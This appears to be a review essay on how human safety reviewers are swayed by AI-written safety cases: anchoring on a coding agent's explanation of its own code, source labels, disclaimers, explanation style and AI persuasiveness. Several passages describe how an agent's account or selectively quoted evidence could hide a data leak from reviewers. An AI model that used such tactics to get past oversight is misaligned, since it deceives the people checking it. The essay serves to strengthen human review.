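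### Reading an agent's account of its own work

A coding agent usually submits an explanation with its code. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that this explanation can anchor even a careful reviewer who has enough time. She reads it before or alongside the code, then checks whether the code does what the agent intended instead of judging the code independently. For example, if the explanation describes a change as tidying up the logging system, she may check that the logs still work but not ask why the new code opens an internet connection.

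For this analysis, a team that includes researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI used public documents to model how a typical AI company might use a coding agent. They then looked for ways that ordinary variation in people's and machines' work could lead to an accident without any single part failing. They ran no experiment and observed no reviewers, and they acknowledge that only the developers have the data needed to determine how strong the anchoring is.

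Carlucci and colleagues also describe how an omission could last. An agent's code, tests and documentation become part of the company's codebase. Agents later read them before writing more, and reviewers use them to decide what is normal. If the first tests never check for leaks, later work may pass them for months, and each pass may make the tests look more reliable.

Their own method has a similar weakness. They used a language model to suggest possible patterns, and they warn that this may have influenced which ones they considered. They recommend treating the patterns as candidates to investigate, not as a complete list.

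### When the AI finds what people missed

An AI draft can also help people catch issues they would otherwise miss. In the remaining third of Tufano's reviews, developers were given a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written it and used GPT-4 to rephrase it, but told the developers it was automatically generated. The final reviews usually included all the planted issues, compared with a median of 50% without help. The developers also added more than five other issues per review, so a complete draft did not stop them from searching. But because every comment in the supplied review was correct, this part of the experiment didn't test whether developers would reject wrong ones.

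An AI also raised some reasonable doubts about the cruise control and collider safety cases. People had written those cases first, as in Siddique's human-initiated exploration, so the AI's suggestions could not have narrowed the original analysis.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues more generally that imperfect AI can be useful. If a person finds 80% of laboratory hazards, an AI finds 70%, and their errors are independent, together they miss 6% (0.2 × 0.3). Adding the AI would also raise a tired person's detection rate from 50% to 85%. These figures are projections, but Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

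Radpour and Siddique disagree largely about how many of the AI's omissions a person will still find. Radpour gets 94% by assuming that the person finds 80% of them. With Siddique's values for the four mechanisms, the person would find only 8%, and the total would be 72%, less than the 80% the person would have found alone. The AI helps if the person finds more than a third of its omissions. Radpour expects human and AI errors to remain mostly independent when the AI only advises, but recognises that uncritical deference would make them overlap. In Tufano's experiment, reading the AI's review first seems to have made them overlap considerably. Procedures that keep a person's first analysis separate are meant to prevent this.

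Changing how the AI writes the draft can prevent some omissions. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built that first prompts a language model to list a system's controllers and the actions each one can take. For every action, the tool then creates four questions: what happens if the controller doesn't take the action, takes it unsafely, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long? The model has to describe a danger or explain why the question doesn't apply, so it can't silently skip one.

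When Tetteh and colleagues used the tool to analyse its own design, it identified hazards that they think ordinary analyses don't naturally raise. For example, somebody could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system. The researchers did not ask safety experts to analyse the same design, so it is unclear whether experts would have missed these hazards.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. On three conventional systems, including an infusion pump, one model's lists averaged 45 unsafe actions per system and another's averaged 183. The longer lists may contain more repetition as well as more hazards, but someone who saw only the shorter ones couldn't tell how much the other model had added. The four questions cover only the actions that the model lists at the start. If it doesn't include sending data over the internet among the coding agent's possible actions,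 the tool's questions won't cover leaks, but the reviewer will still receive a table with every cell filled in.

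## How source labels change a reviewer's judgement

A source label states who or what produced a piece of material, and it may be false. If the cover page of the 60-page draft credits the safety team, the reviewer may check the hazards less closely than if it credits an AI system, even though the other 59 pages are identical. Most experiments on source labels use short texts and lay readers. The closest evidence about professionals comes from auditors, and none of the experiments below used real safety cases.

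### Separating the label from the text

An AI-written safety case can affect a reviewer through its text and through her knowledge that an AI wrote it. Researchers can't separate these effects if every label in the experiment is truthful. To measure the effect of the label, they have to vary it while keeping the text the same. They can then measure the effect of the real source by comparing texts from different sources that carry the same label.

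Suppose they do this with flawed safety cases and record how many the reviewers accept:

| Real author | Labelled as human-written | Labelled as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 55% | 45% |
| AI | 75% | 55% |

Labelling a text as human-written rather than AI-written raises acceptance by 10 percentage points if a human wrote it and by 20 if an AI did, an average of 15 points. Reviewers also accept AI text more often than human text, by 20 points when both are labelled human and by 10 when both are labelled AI, which again averages 15 points. If researchers used only truthful labels, the AI's more persuasive writing and the reviewers' caution about AI would cancel out. The researchers would find 55% acceptance for both kinds of author and might conclude that authorship made no difference.

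The interaction is the difference between the two label effects, which is 10 points here. It would mean the label matters more for AI text, perhaps because reviewers overlook a vague phrase from a colleague but notice it when they know an AI wrote it.

Something like this cancellation seems to happen in practice. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned who had written them. In that research, people also rated AI-written advertisements above human-written ones, but the margin was smaller when they knew the source.

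Experiments that fully separate the effect of a label from the effect of the actual source are less common. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) did this by recording the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at pictures of real and AI-generated faces. The brain responses they measured did not differ between the two kinds of face, but a response associated with re-evaluating what one sees was stronger when the label was false than when there was no label. The researchers chose AI faces that people could recognise as artificial, so participants may have noticed that some labels were wrong. A reviewer reading a fluent safety case may not be able to tell that its label is wrong.

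### The same comments under five labels

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) varied only the source label. They gave 505 adults in the United States a short introduction to logical fallacies. Each participant then read 32 comments on news articles and rated how logically accurate the reasoning was, from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people should stick to the tradition of fearing snakes because that fear had long saved lives in Nepal.

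People had written all the comments with AI assistance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one of four descriptions of the source, or none, for all 32 comments. At the end, participants rated how much they trusted the commenter.

| Label | Rating of sound comments | Rating of fallacious comments | Gap | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 3.69 |
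| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 3.06 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 2.93 |
| No label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 2.83 |

The labels made no significant difference to the ratings of sound comments, so there was no sign that people discounted good reasoning because it was attributed to an AI. But fallacious comments scored almost a point higher with a human label than with no label. The human label seems to have reduced people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell good reasoning from bad. If it had only lowered their threshold for accepting a comment, ratings of sound comments should have risen too.

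Participants who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also took less time, about 25 minutes on average compared with 28 for everyone else. They may have read less carefully because they trusted the source. Confidence was about the same under all four labels, so it did not reveal any difference in care. The results for reasoning and trust also held among the 415 participants who correctly recalled afterwards what they had been told about the source.

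The order of the words in the label also affected ratings. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had the ideas and an AI polished them, and "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse. Fallacious comments scored 3.37 under the first label and 2.59 under the second. If an engineer and an AI system have passed a safety case back and forth ten times, either label may be defensible, and the developer chooses which one to use.

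These effects are very large for a single sentence about authorship to produce, and other experiments have found smaller effects or none, so the result needs replication. The participants were lay people who read only a few lines and had little at stake. A safety engineer can use more knowledge to judge an argument, but she may also have better reasons to trust it because a colleague wrote it.

### A penalty for AI or a premium for people?

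Trust was 0.76 points higher under the human label than under the AI label. Compared with no label, trust was 0.86 points higher under the human label and 0.10 points higher under the AI label, though the 0.10 difference was not statistically significant. With no label as the baseline, the gap therefore reflects extra trust in human authors rather than a penalty for AI. Ratings of fallacious comments followed the same pattern.

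But "no label" may not be a neutral baseline. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rank the five kinds of source, 461 of the 505 put undisclosed sources last, and many described them as suspicious or hard to evaluate. Participants who saw no label may also have assumed that an AI wrote the comments. In that case, the AI label only confirmed what they already believed, and the comparison can't separate a penalty for the AI label from a premium for the other labels.

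An earlier British experiment, reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), did find that an AI label made an article seem less accurate than no label. In mid-2024, the researchers showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The statement lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale.

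Readers' assumptions about unlabelled text could explain why the two results differ. In 2024, people reading what looked like a BBC article probably assumed that a journalist had written it, whereas by 2026 people reading anonymous comments might well have suspected AI. Wang and colleagues also found that the label had a smaller negative effect on people who had first read that AI increasingly produces news articles. Perhaps reading this made them suspect that AI had written the unlabelled version too. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

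Akpinar and colleagues studied readers who knew the subject. They recruited 69 people with training in statistics or computer science, most of whom had doctorates, to judge abstracts of machine-learning papers. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, one that a language model had edited, and one that the model had written from the rest of the paper. Some readers learned which version they had, while the others had to guess. Readers then rated their trust on a scale from −2 to 2:

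| Real source | Average trust when readers had to guess | Average trust when readers knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues found that readers who knew the source gave more credit to abstracts with a human author, including those an AI had edited, but did not trust AI-written ones less. This pattern resembles a preference for human authors, but they report average scores for each group and no test of whether the increases differ. With 69 readers, chance could easily produce such differences.

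The team also concludes that disclosure itself may raise trust, even in abstracts written entirely by AI, but the figures for those abstracts give little support to this. Average trust was significantly above zero among readers who knew the source and not among those who guessed, but the two averages, 0.54 and 0.51, are almost the same.

How a company should train its reviewers would depend on whether they penalise evidence from AI or give a premium to evidence from people. Reviewers who penalise AI waste sound evidence and need encouragement to use it, while those who give people a premium need to check a colleague's work as strictly as they already check the AI's.

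### Trust in the person who discloses

A label can also change what people think of an author without changing what they think of the text. Akpinar and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which disclosing AI use consistently reduced people's trust in individuals and organisations. The explanation given was that using AI made them seem less legitimate. Trust fell less among people with positive views of AI. Akpinar and colleagues also describe a study by Rae in which an AI label did not change trust in the quality of the text, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working.

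A reviewer could therefore think less of an engineer who admits to using AI, yet accept his hazard analysis just as readily. Disclosure puts the honest engineer at a disadvantage, because a colleague who used the same AI and kept quiet about it would seem more competent.

### Does an AI label make people read more carefully?

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, suggest that a source label may change how people judge advice. They wrote advice on eight personal-finance problems, each in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and a member of an online forum. The facts, figures and recommendation for each problem stayed the same across the three versions. They showed the advice with a correct source label, a false one or none to 285 adults in the United States, who rated it on ten questions.

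The planner's style beat the AI's style on nine of the ten questions overall, and on eight of ten when there was no label. Much of the preference for the planner's advice therefore came from how it was written. People also rated AI-style advice 0.42 standard deviations higher on overall quality and on fit to the person's situation when it was falsely labelled with another source's name than when it had no label. But correct labels raised ratings of fit by almost as much (0.40), so for fit, having a label may have mattered more than which label it was.

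The idea about scrutiny comes from comparing how people rated the two styles under each label. When advice was labelled as an AI's, people rated the planner's style as more readable than the AI's by 0.49 standard deviations and less misleading by 0.47. Under a planner's label, the two styles' ratings differed mainly on readability. Kapadia and colleagues take this as a sign that people examine advice more closely when they think it comes from an AI and defer more to a human expert.

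This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The difference in readability was slightly larger under the planner's label, at 0.57, so most of the support comes from the question about misleading advice. Kapadia and colleagues caution that these comparisons were descriptive and do not confirm a causal effect. All three versions also contained the same substance, so any difference people noticed was one of style. Researchers would have to put mistakes in the text to show that an AI label helps reviewers find them.

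Nahar and colleagues did include mistakes, and found that people caught them about as well with an AI label as with no label. A human label may make people less careful, which fits these results better than the idea that an AI label makes them more careful.

### How trust can fall while influence stays the same

A label can also lower trust in a text without making it less influential. Wang and colleagues found that the ChatGPT label made readers see the article as less accurate and reduced their interest in the policy, but did not significantly affect their support for it.

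Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) describes another test of persuasion, in which more than 1,500 people read AI-written arguments about subjects such as paying college athletes. The researchers labelled the arguments as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left them unlabelled. The labels changed who people thought had written the argument, but did not significantly affect their support for the policy, how accurate they found the argument or whether they intended to share it. The lack of a significant effect on perceived accuracy in this study may be because "expert AI model" sounds more reliable than plain "AI".

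The gap exists partly because an argument can give reasons that readers can judge for themselves. If an AI-written case includes the claim that the coding agent has internet access, a reader can confirm this from the agent's permissions without having to trust the author.

She may also have nothing to replace the AI's answer with. In the earlier example, she lowered her estimate of the risk to 8% after seeing the AI's figure, a weight of advice of 0.75. If a label on the draft lowers her trust in it from 7 out of 10 to 5 but she has no better source, she may still settle on 8%, leaving her weight of advice unchanged. A company that surveyed its reviewers about trust would then find that the label had an effect, even though it had not changed their decisions.

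Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, looked for the same gap in conversations about personal conflicts. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real dispute with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the participant's side. Some participants saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

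- The basic banner said that the chatbot was an AI and not a human.
- The sycophancy banner warned that it might agree with people even when they were wrong.
- The impact banner added that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on anything the team measured. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. But neither significantly changed how right participants thought they had been, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects what people think of the chatbot when they reflect on it, while the pleasure of feeling understood continues to affect their judgement. People may also doubt that flattery works on them, even if they accept that it works on others.

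The gap is less clear than the title implies. The warnings reduced participants' belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 drop in trust in performance. The team had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the margins of error on those two results extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so an effect of that size remains possible. The result for repairing the relationship under the impact banner is stronger because its margin of error excludes an improvement of 0.15.

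Flattery should affect safety reviewers less than it does people in an argument, because reviewers are judging someone else's system. But a reviewer who hopes to approve a release could welcome a draft that agrees with her.

### Auditors and AI specialists

Like a safety reviewer, an auditor checks a claim made by people who want her to accept it. For example, a company might value its loans at $100 million, a figure that depends on how many borrowers will fail to repay. If a specialist at the audit firm thinks the loans are worth $90 million, the auditor has to decide how large a reduction to propose.

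In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found that auditors proposed smaller adjustments to management's estimate when such contradictory evidence came from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist. In the loan example, an auditor might propose a cut of $8 million after hearing from the specialist but only $5 million after getting the same evidence from the AI. The weight of advice would then be 0.8 for the specialist and 0.5 for the AI.

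The difference was greatest when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs, possibly because such an estimate already seems reliable and auditors who doubt the AI can easily accept it instead.

The effect on a safety review would depend on whether the AI's evidence supports or contradicts the developer's claim. Reviewers who discount AI evidence that the coding agent is safe become stricter. But Commerford and colleagues studied evidence against a claim, and discounting such evidence makes a reviewer more lenient. Suppose an AI system reports a violation in one of the 2,000 transcripts, and a single violation would defeat the claim about the coding agent. A reviewer who would stop the approval if a colleague had reported the violation might attribute the AI's report to a grading error.

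Giving an AI less weight isn't always a mistake. An auditor can ask a human specialist how he reached his figure, and the specialist may be held responsible for it. Professionals in the experiment treated the two sources differently, but whether they should have depends on how accurate the AI was and whether they could check its work.

Later accounting research examines when source labels change judgement. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) argue that auditors probably use the source as a mental shortcut, especially when they are not thinking deeply about the evidence. If so, a label would have more influence in a two-day review than in a two-month one. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that professionals' reluctance to use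 algorithms depends heavily on context.

Gies College of Business (2025) reports on a study by Ulla and Commerford, two of the researchers from the 2022 experiment, which found that how a firm describes its AI's adaptability affects how much people trust and rely on the AI. The effect of an "AI-generated" label can therefore vary with how the AI is described. For example, reviewers may respond differently to "graded by a fixed model" and "graded by a model that learns from each review", even if the grades are the same.

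### Disclaimers and partial labels

Unlike a source label, a disclaimer usually warns that the material may be wrong. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that even a specific warning may have little effect, and a general one probably has less. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) raises the possibility that disclaimers can increase trust. One of the study's 52 participants explained that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

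This evidence is weak because it comes from written comments, not from a measured increase in trust. Moving the disclaimer or making it bold did not significantly change how much people felt it had influenced them. But their answers may not mean much, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the version rated most influential.

If only part of a document is labelled, readers may also draw conclusions from a missing label. Mitrevska and colleagues summarise research on the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some disputed items made the items without warnings seem more credible. The effect persisted after researchers explained how they had chosen which items to label. These were warnings about false content, so labels that only name an AI might work differently. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern that people could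 trust inaccurate text more if it has no AI label, because they assume a person wrote it.

Some change in belief is justified. Suppose a safety case has 100 passages and an AI wrote 60 of them:

| AI-written passages with a label | Passages without a label | AI-written share of those without a label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% |
| 5 | 95 | 58% |
| 45 | 55 | 27% |
| 60 | 40 | 0% |

A missing label is fair evidence that a person wrote the passage if the developer labels 45 of the AI's passages, but almost no evidence if the developer labels only five. The reviewer can't tell which is the case without knowing how thorough the labelling was. Either way, a missing label doesn't show that the passage is correct. The results from Nahar and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who assumes people wrote the unlabelled passages may also miss more of the bad reasoning in them.

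Their experiment can't test this directly, because each participant saw only one kind of label. Participants who saw unlabelled comments trusted them less than others trusted human-labelled ones, but they had no labelled comments to compare them with. Mitrevska and colleagues describe a study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb host profiles that were all written by humans. An AI label lowered readers' trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A safety case that labels only some passages creates that sort of mixture.

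### Showing or hiding the source

One argument for showing the source is that reviewers need it to judge whether two pieces of evidence are independent. A second AI grader adds little if it is a copy of the first and makes the same mistakes, but reviewers can't tell this from the grades. The label "AI-generated" is too vague to help. It should name the models that produced the grades and state whether the grader and the agent under test are versions of the same model.

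The reviewer also has to know who is responsible for the work. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 17 teachers and administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan. Participants treated a teacher's disclosure of AI use as information about whether the teacher had reviewed the material. Reviewers of safety evidence could similarly take "AI-generated" to mean "unchecked", or an engineer's name to mean that the engineer had read every transcript. A more informative label would show, for example, that an AI graded all 2,000 transcripts and a named engineer read 60 of them.

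The case for hiding the source is that who wrote an argument doesn't affect whether its conclusion follows from its premises. A test that doesn't resemble the company's real work is poor evidence, regardless of whether a person or an AI designed it. Without a label, the reviewer has less reason to excuse a colleague's faulty argument or dismiss an AI's sound objection.

However, removing the label doesn't stop people from guessing. In the experiment with research abstracts, readers who had to guess the source were right in 35 of 98 cases, about the rate expected by chance, and recognised only 3 of 33 AI-written abstracts. They often commented on signs of AI writing, while readers who knew the source commented more on evidence and results. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the source distracts people from the quality of the work. The distraction may be partly due to the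 researchers asking those readers to guess, but a curious reviewer may guess without being asked.

Reviewers can also tell the source of some evidence without a label. A reviewer who receives 2,000 graded transcripts the morning after the tests finished will know that no person graded them. If she doesn't know which model graded them, she can't allow for the errors it may share with the agent.

Hiding the source therefore makes most sense while a reviewer judges the reasoning, and much less sense when she combines the results into an estimate of risk. A developer could hide it for the first task and reveal it for the second. The developer would have to hide the engineers' names as well as the AI's for her to judge the reasoning on its content alone, because the fallacies in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were most convincing under the labels that put a human first.

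## How the detail and style of an explanation change a reviewer's judgement

Two safety cases that make the same claim from the same evidence can affect a reviewer very differently, even if she doesn't know who wrote them. A company that worries about reviewers accepting claims too easily might ask its AI system to explain itself more fully. Whether this helps depends on what the AI adds, because "more explanation" can mean at least four things: greater length, a more persuasive style, stated confidence, and material that makes a claim easier to check.

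### Four versions of one claim

Suppose the draft on the coding agent contains the sentence "The agent altered no files outside its task in 2,000 test tasks." An AI system could expand it in four ways:

| What the AI adds | The new version |
|---|---|
| Length | "The agent altered no files outside its task in 2,000 test tasks. Such files may belong to other teams, and unexpected changes to them can cause delays. It is therefore important for an agent to leave them alone, and in these tests it did." |
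| Persuasive style | "Through 2,000 demanding tests, the agent showed flawless discipline and never once strayed outside its task." |
| Stated confidence | "We are very confident that the agent altered no files outside its task in 2,000 test tasks." |
| Material for checking | "The agent altered no files outside its task in 2,000 test tasks. The file-change logs are linked here. The AI grader was unsure about 14 tasks, listed below. We discarded two earlier runs, also linked." |

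Only the last version gives the reviewer new facts that she can check. Stated confidence could also be useful, but only if the AI is right more often when it expresses confidence. The four usually occur together. For example, a list of logs also makes a document longer. Researchers therefore have to vary one while keeping the others fixed.

### When checking is worth the effort

Verification cost is the time and effort a reviewer needs to check a claim. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh this cost against the benefit of checking an AI's answer, often without realising it, and accept the answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. They therefore see over-reliance as avoidable.

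A simple version of this account is that a reviewer checks a claim if:

chance the claim is flawed × chance a check reveals the flaw × harm avoided > verification cost

Suppose a reviewer thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being flawed, a check would reveal 80% of flaws, and accepting a flawed claim does as much harm as losing 50 hours of work. The expected gain from checking is 0.1 × 0.8 × 50, or 4 hours. If she needs 6 hours to find and read the evidence, checking takes more time than it is expected to save, so she accepts the claim unchecked. If a link to the right log cuts that to 1 hour, she checks. Over 100 such claims, ten of them flawed, she would accept all ten flawed claims without the links and two with them.

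Added length can have the opposite effect. If a check takes 3 hours, she will do it. But if the AI adds several pages that she must read to find out what the test involved, the check may take 5 hours and no longer be worthwhile. Persuasive writing can also discourage her from checking, even when the check is no harder. If it lowers her estimate of the chance of a flaw from 10% to 5%, the expected gain from checking falls to 2 hours, less than the 3 hours the check takes.

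The harm from releasing a dangerous system could far outweigh 50 hours of work, which would justify much more checking. But the reviewer has only two days, so spending longer on one claim leaves less time for the others.

### The same path in two formats

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by tracing the path.

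The highlighted path did not clearly change over-reliance in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, but it reduced over-reliance in mazes 50 squares wide. The cost-benefit account predicts the results for the smallest and largest mazes, because solving a small maze is almost as easy as checking a path through it, whereas the path saves a lot of work in a large one. The researchers had expected some benefit in the medium mazes too.

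They then replaced the highlighting with a written list of steps, such as "left, up, right". The list described the same path, but people had to trace it onto the maze themselves. Over-reliance was higher than with highlighting and no different from when people saw no explanation. So the list gave people enough information to find the AI's mistakes, but it made checking too laborious.

In a small follow-up, the researchers made the mistakes more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong suggestion. They saw only about 45 in total, so the true rate may not be zero, but the result suggests that people rarely accept an error they can plainly see. Paying more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

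The mazes were a favourable test of explanations because every wrong answer came with an explanation that exposed it. An AI that explains why a transcript contains no violation could quote only the harmless parts, much as the trained models in Wen and colleagues' experiment quoted their passages selectively. The reviewer could check the explanation easily but would be unlikely to find the flaw, and she might feel more certain because she had checked.

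*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify an AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification however the AI explains itself. Some claims in a safety case are easy to verify. For example, the reviewer can confirm from a log that the coding agent changed no other files. But the reviewer can't tell from any single document whether the test tasks resemble the company's real work, so a fuller explanation of that claim may make it more convincing without making it easier to verify.

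### Longer answers and more confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations and their stated confidence separately. They asked 179 people to estimate how likely it was that a language model had answered exam or trivia questions correctly. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others had a short one of 24 to 34 words, or only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The stated confidence was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and the researchers used each wording about equally often for every question, regardless of the model's actual confidence.

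Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis found moderate evidence of no real difference.

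Participants could do little to check the answers, because most lacked specialist knowledge and the researchers told those judging trivia answers not to look anything up. The experiment therefore shows that length sways people who can't check an answer, but it doesn't show that a long explanation is useless to an engineer who has the logs and the time to read them.

Confident wording also had a strong effect, which could be useful if the wording were accurate. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better (scoring about 0.75 to 0.78) than people did after reading the models' ordinary explanations (about 0.6). Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed their data, selecting the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that people's judgements were noticeably better in those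 cases. They didn't test this in a new experiment, and the models are now old.

If a safety draft contains the phrase "very confident", a reviewer needs to know how often such statements have been right. The company could work this out for grades on transcripts by having people regrade a sample. It would be much harder for a claim that a future system won't misbehave, because there may be no record of whether similar claims proved true.

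### Reasons that make people agree

Many early studies of explainable AI found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their results, even if it didn't help them spot its mistakes.

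Bansal and colleagues asked 1,626 people either to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI they used was about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit beyond showing the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not these were right. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that checking a written argument about a passage takes about as much effort as answering the question oneself, so the explanations gave people little reason to check.

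In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of a language model's explanation affects people's decisions. Their 320 online participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. They saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was right about 70% of the time. Some saw no explanation, while others saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive one. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length and reading difficulty. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

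People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw none. With mild persuasion, the increase was slightly smaller and not statistically significant. It was smaller still with extreme persuasion, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. People also took much longer to decide after reading the extreme version. None of the explanations clearly changed how often people were right.

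To understand why, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong predictions. Without explanations, people were noticeably more likely to follow the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, they followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation.

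Explanations could make reviewers' judgement worse without changing their accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and its explanations make reviewers follow its right predictions 3 percentage points more often and its wrong ones 7 points more often. The first effect adds 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points to their accuracy, and the second subtracts 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points. A company that monitored only accuracy would miss that its reviewers were accepting more flawed claims.

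The increase under neutral explanations also suggests that removing persuasive language from a safety draft won't be enough. People may agree more just because the AI has given a reason. Marusich's participants had feedback that could teach them when to doubt the AI, but safety reviewers seldom get such feedback.

Asking reviewers which explanations they prefer may not help either. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, had 98 people judge 40 factual claims with optional advice in eight styles, including a plain statement of the key evidence, a step-by-step argument and a set of probing questions. Advice in every style made people more confident, but only five of the styles significantly improved their accuracy. People's favourite style, which mixed the relevant facts with distracting context, wasn't one of those five. They ranked the plain statement in the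 middle, although it did significantly improve their accuracy. Each style appeared with just five claims, so some of these differences may be due to the claims rather than the styles.

### Is a convincing safety case evidence of safety?

AI systems can now persuade people more effectively than elite debaters can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, an AI or a human tried to change someone's mind about a British policy question. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win large bonuses. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about something else,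 and the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

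Across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The researchers didn't vary accuracy, so these links don't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones. But they give little reason to expect an ordinary reader to become suspicious when a fluent text contains errors.

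A safety engineer would know more than these participants and could look things up. Knowledge may offer some protection, since the AI's lead was slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Most of the effect also faded, with the AI's influence falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, but that won't help a reviewer who has to decide within days.

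How much she can conclude from being convinced depends on how often the same writer could convince her that an unsafe system was safe. Suppose she begins by thinking that a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe:

| Writer of the safety case | Convinces her if the system is safe | Convinces her if it is unsafe | Chance it is safe, given that she is convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 20% | 80% |
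| Highly persuasive | 95% | 76% | 56% |

The highly persuasive writer makes a convincing case for more of the safe systems, but a convincing case from this writer is much weaker evidence that a system is safe.

One reply is that sound arguments also persuade people, as they should, so a reviewer who distrusted every convincing case would reject the best ones. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A convincing case is therefore still some evidence that a system is safe, provided the writer can make a more convincing case for a safe system than for an unsafe one.

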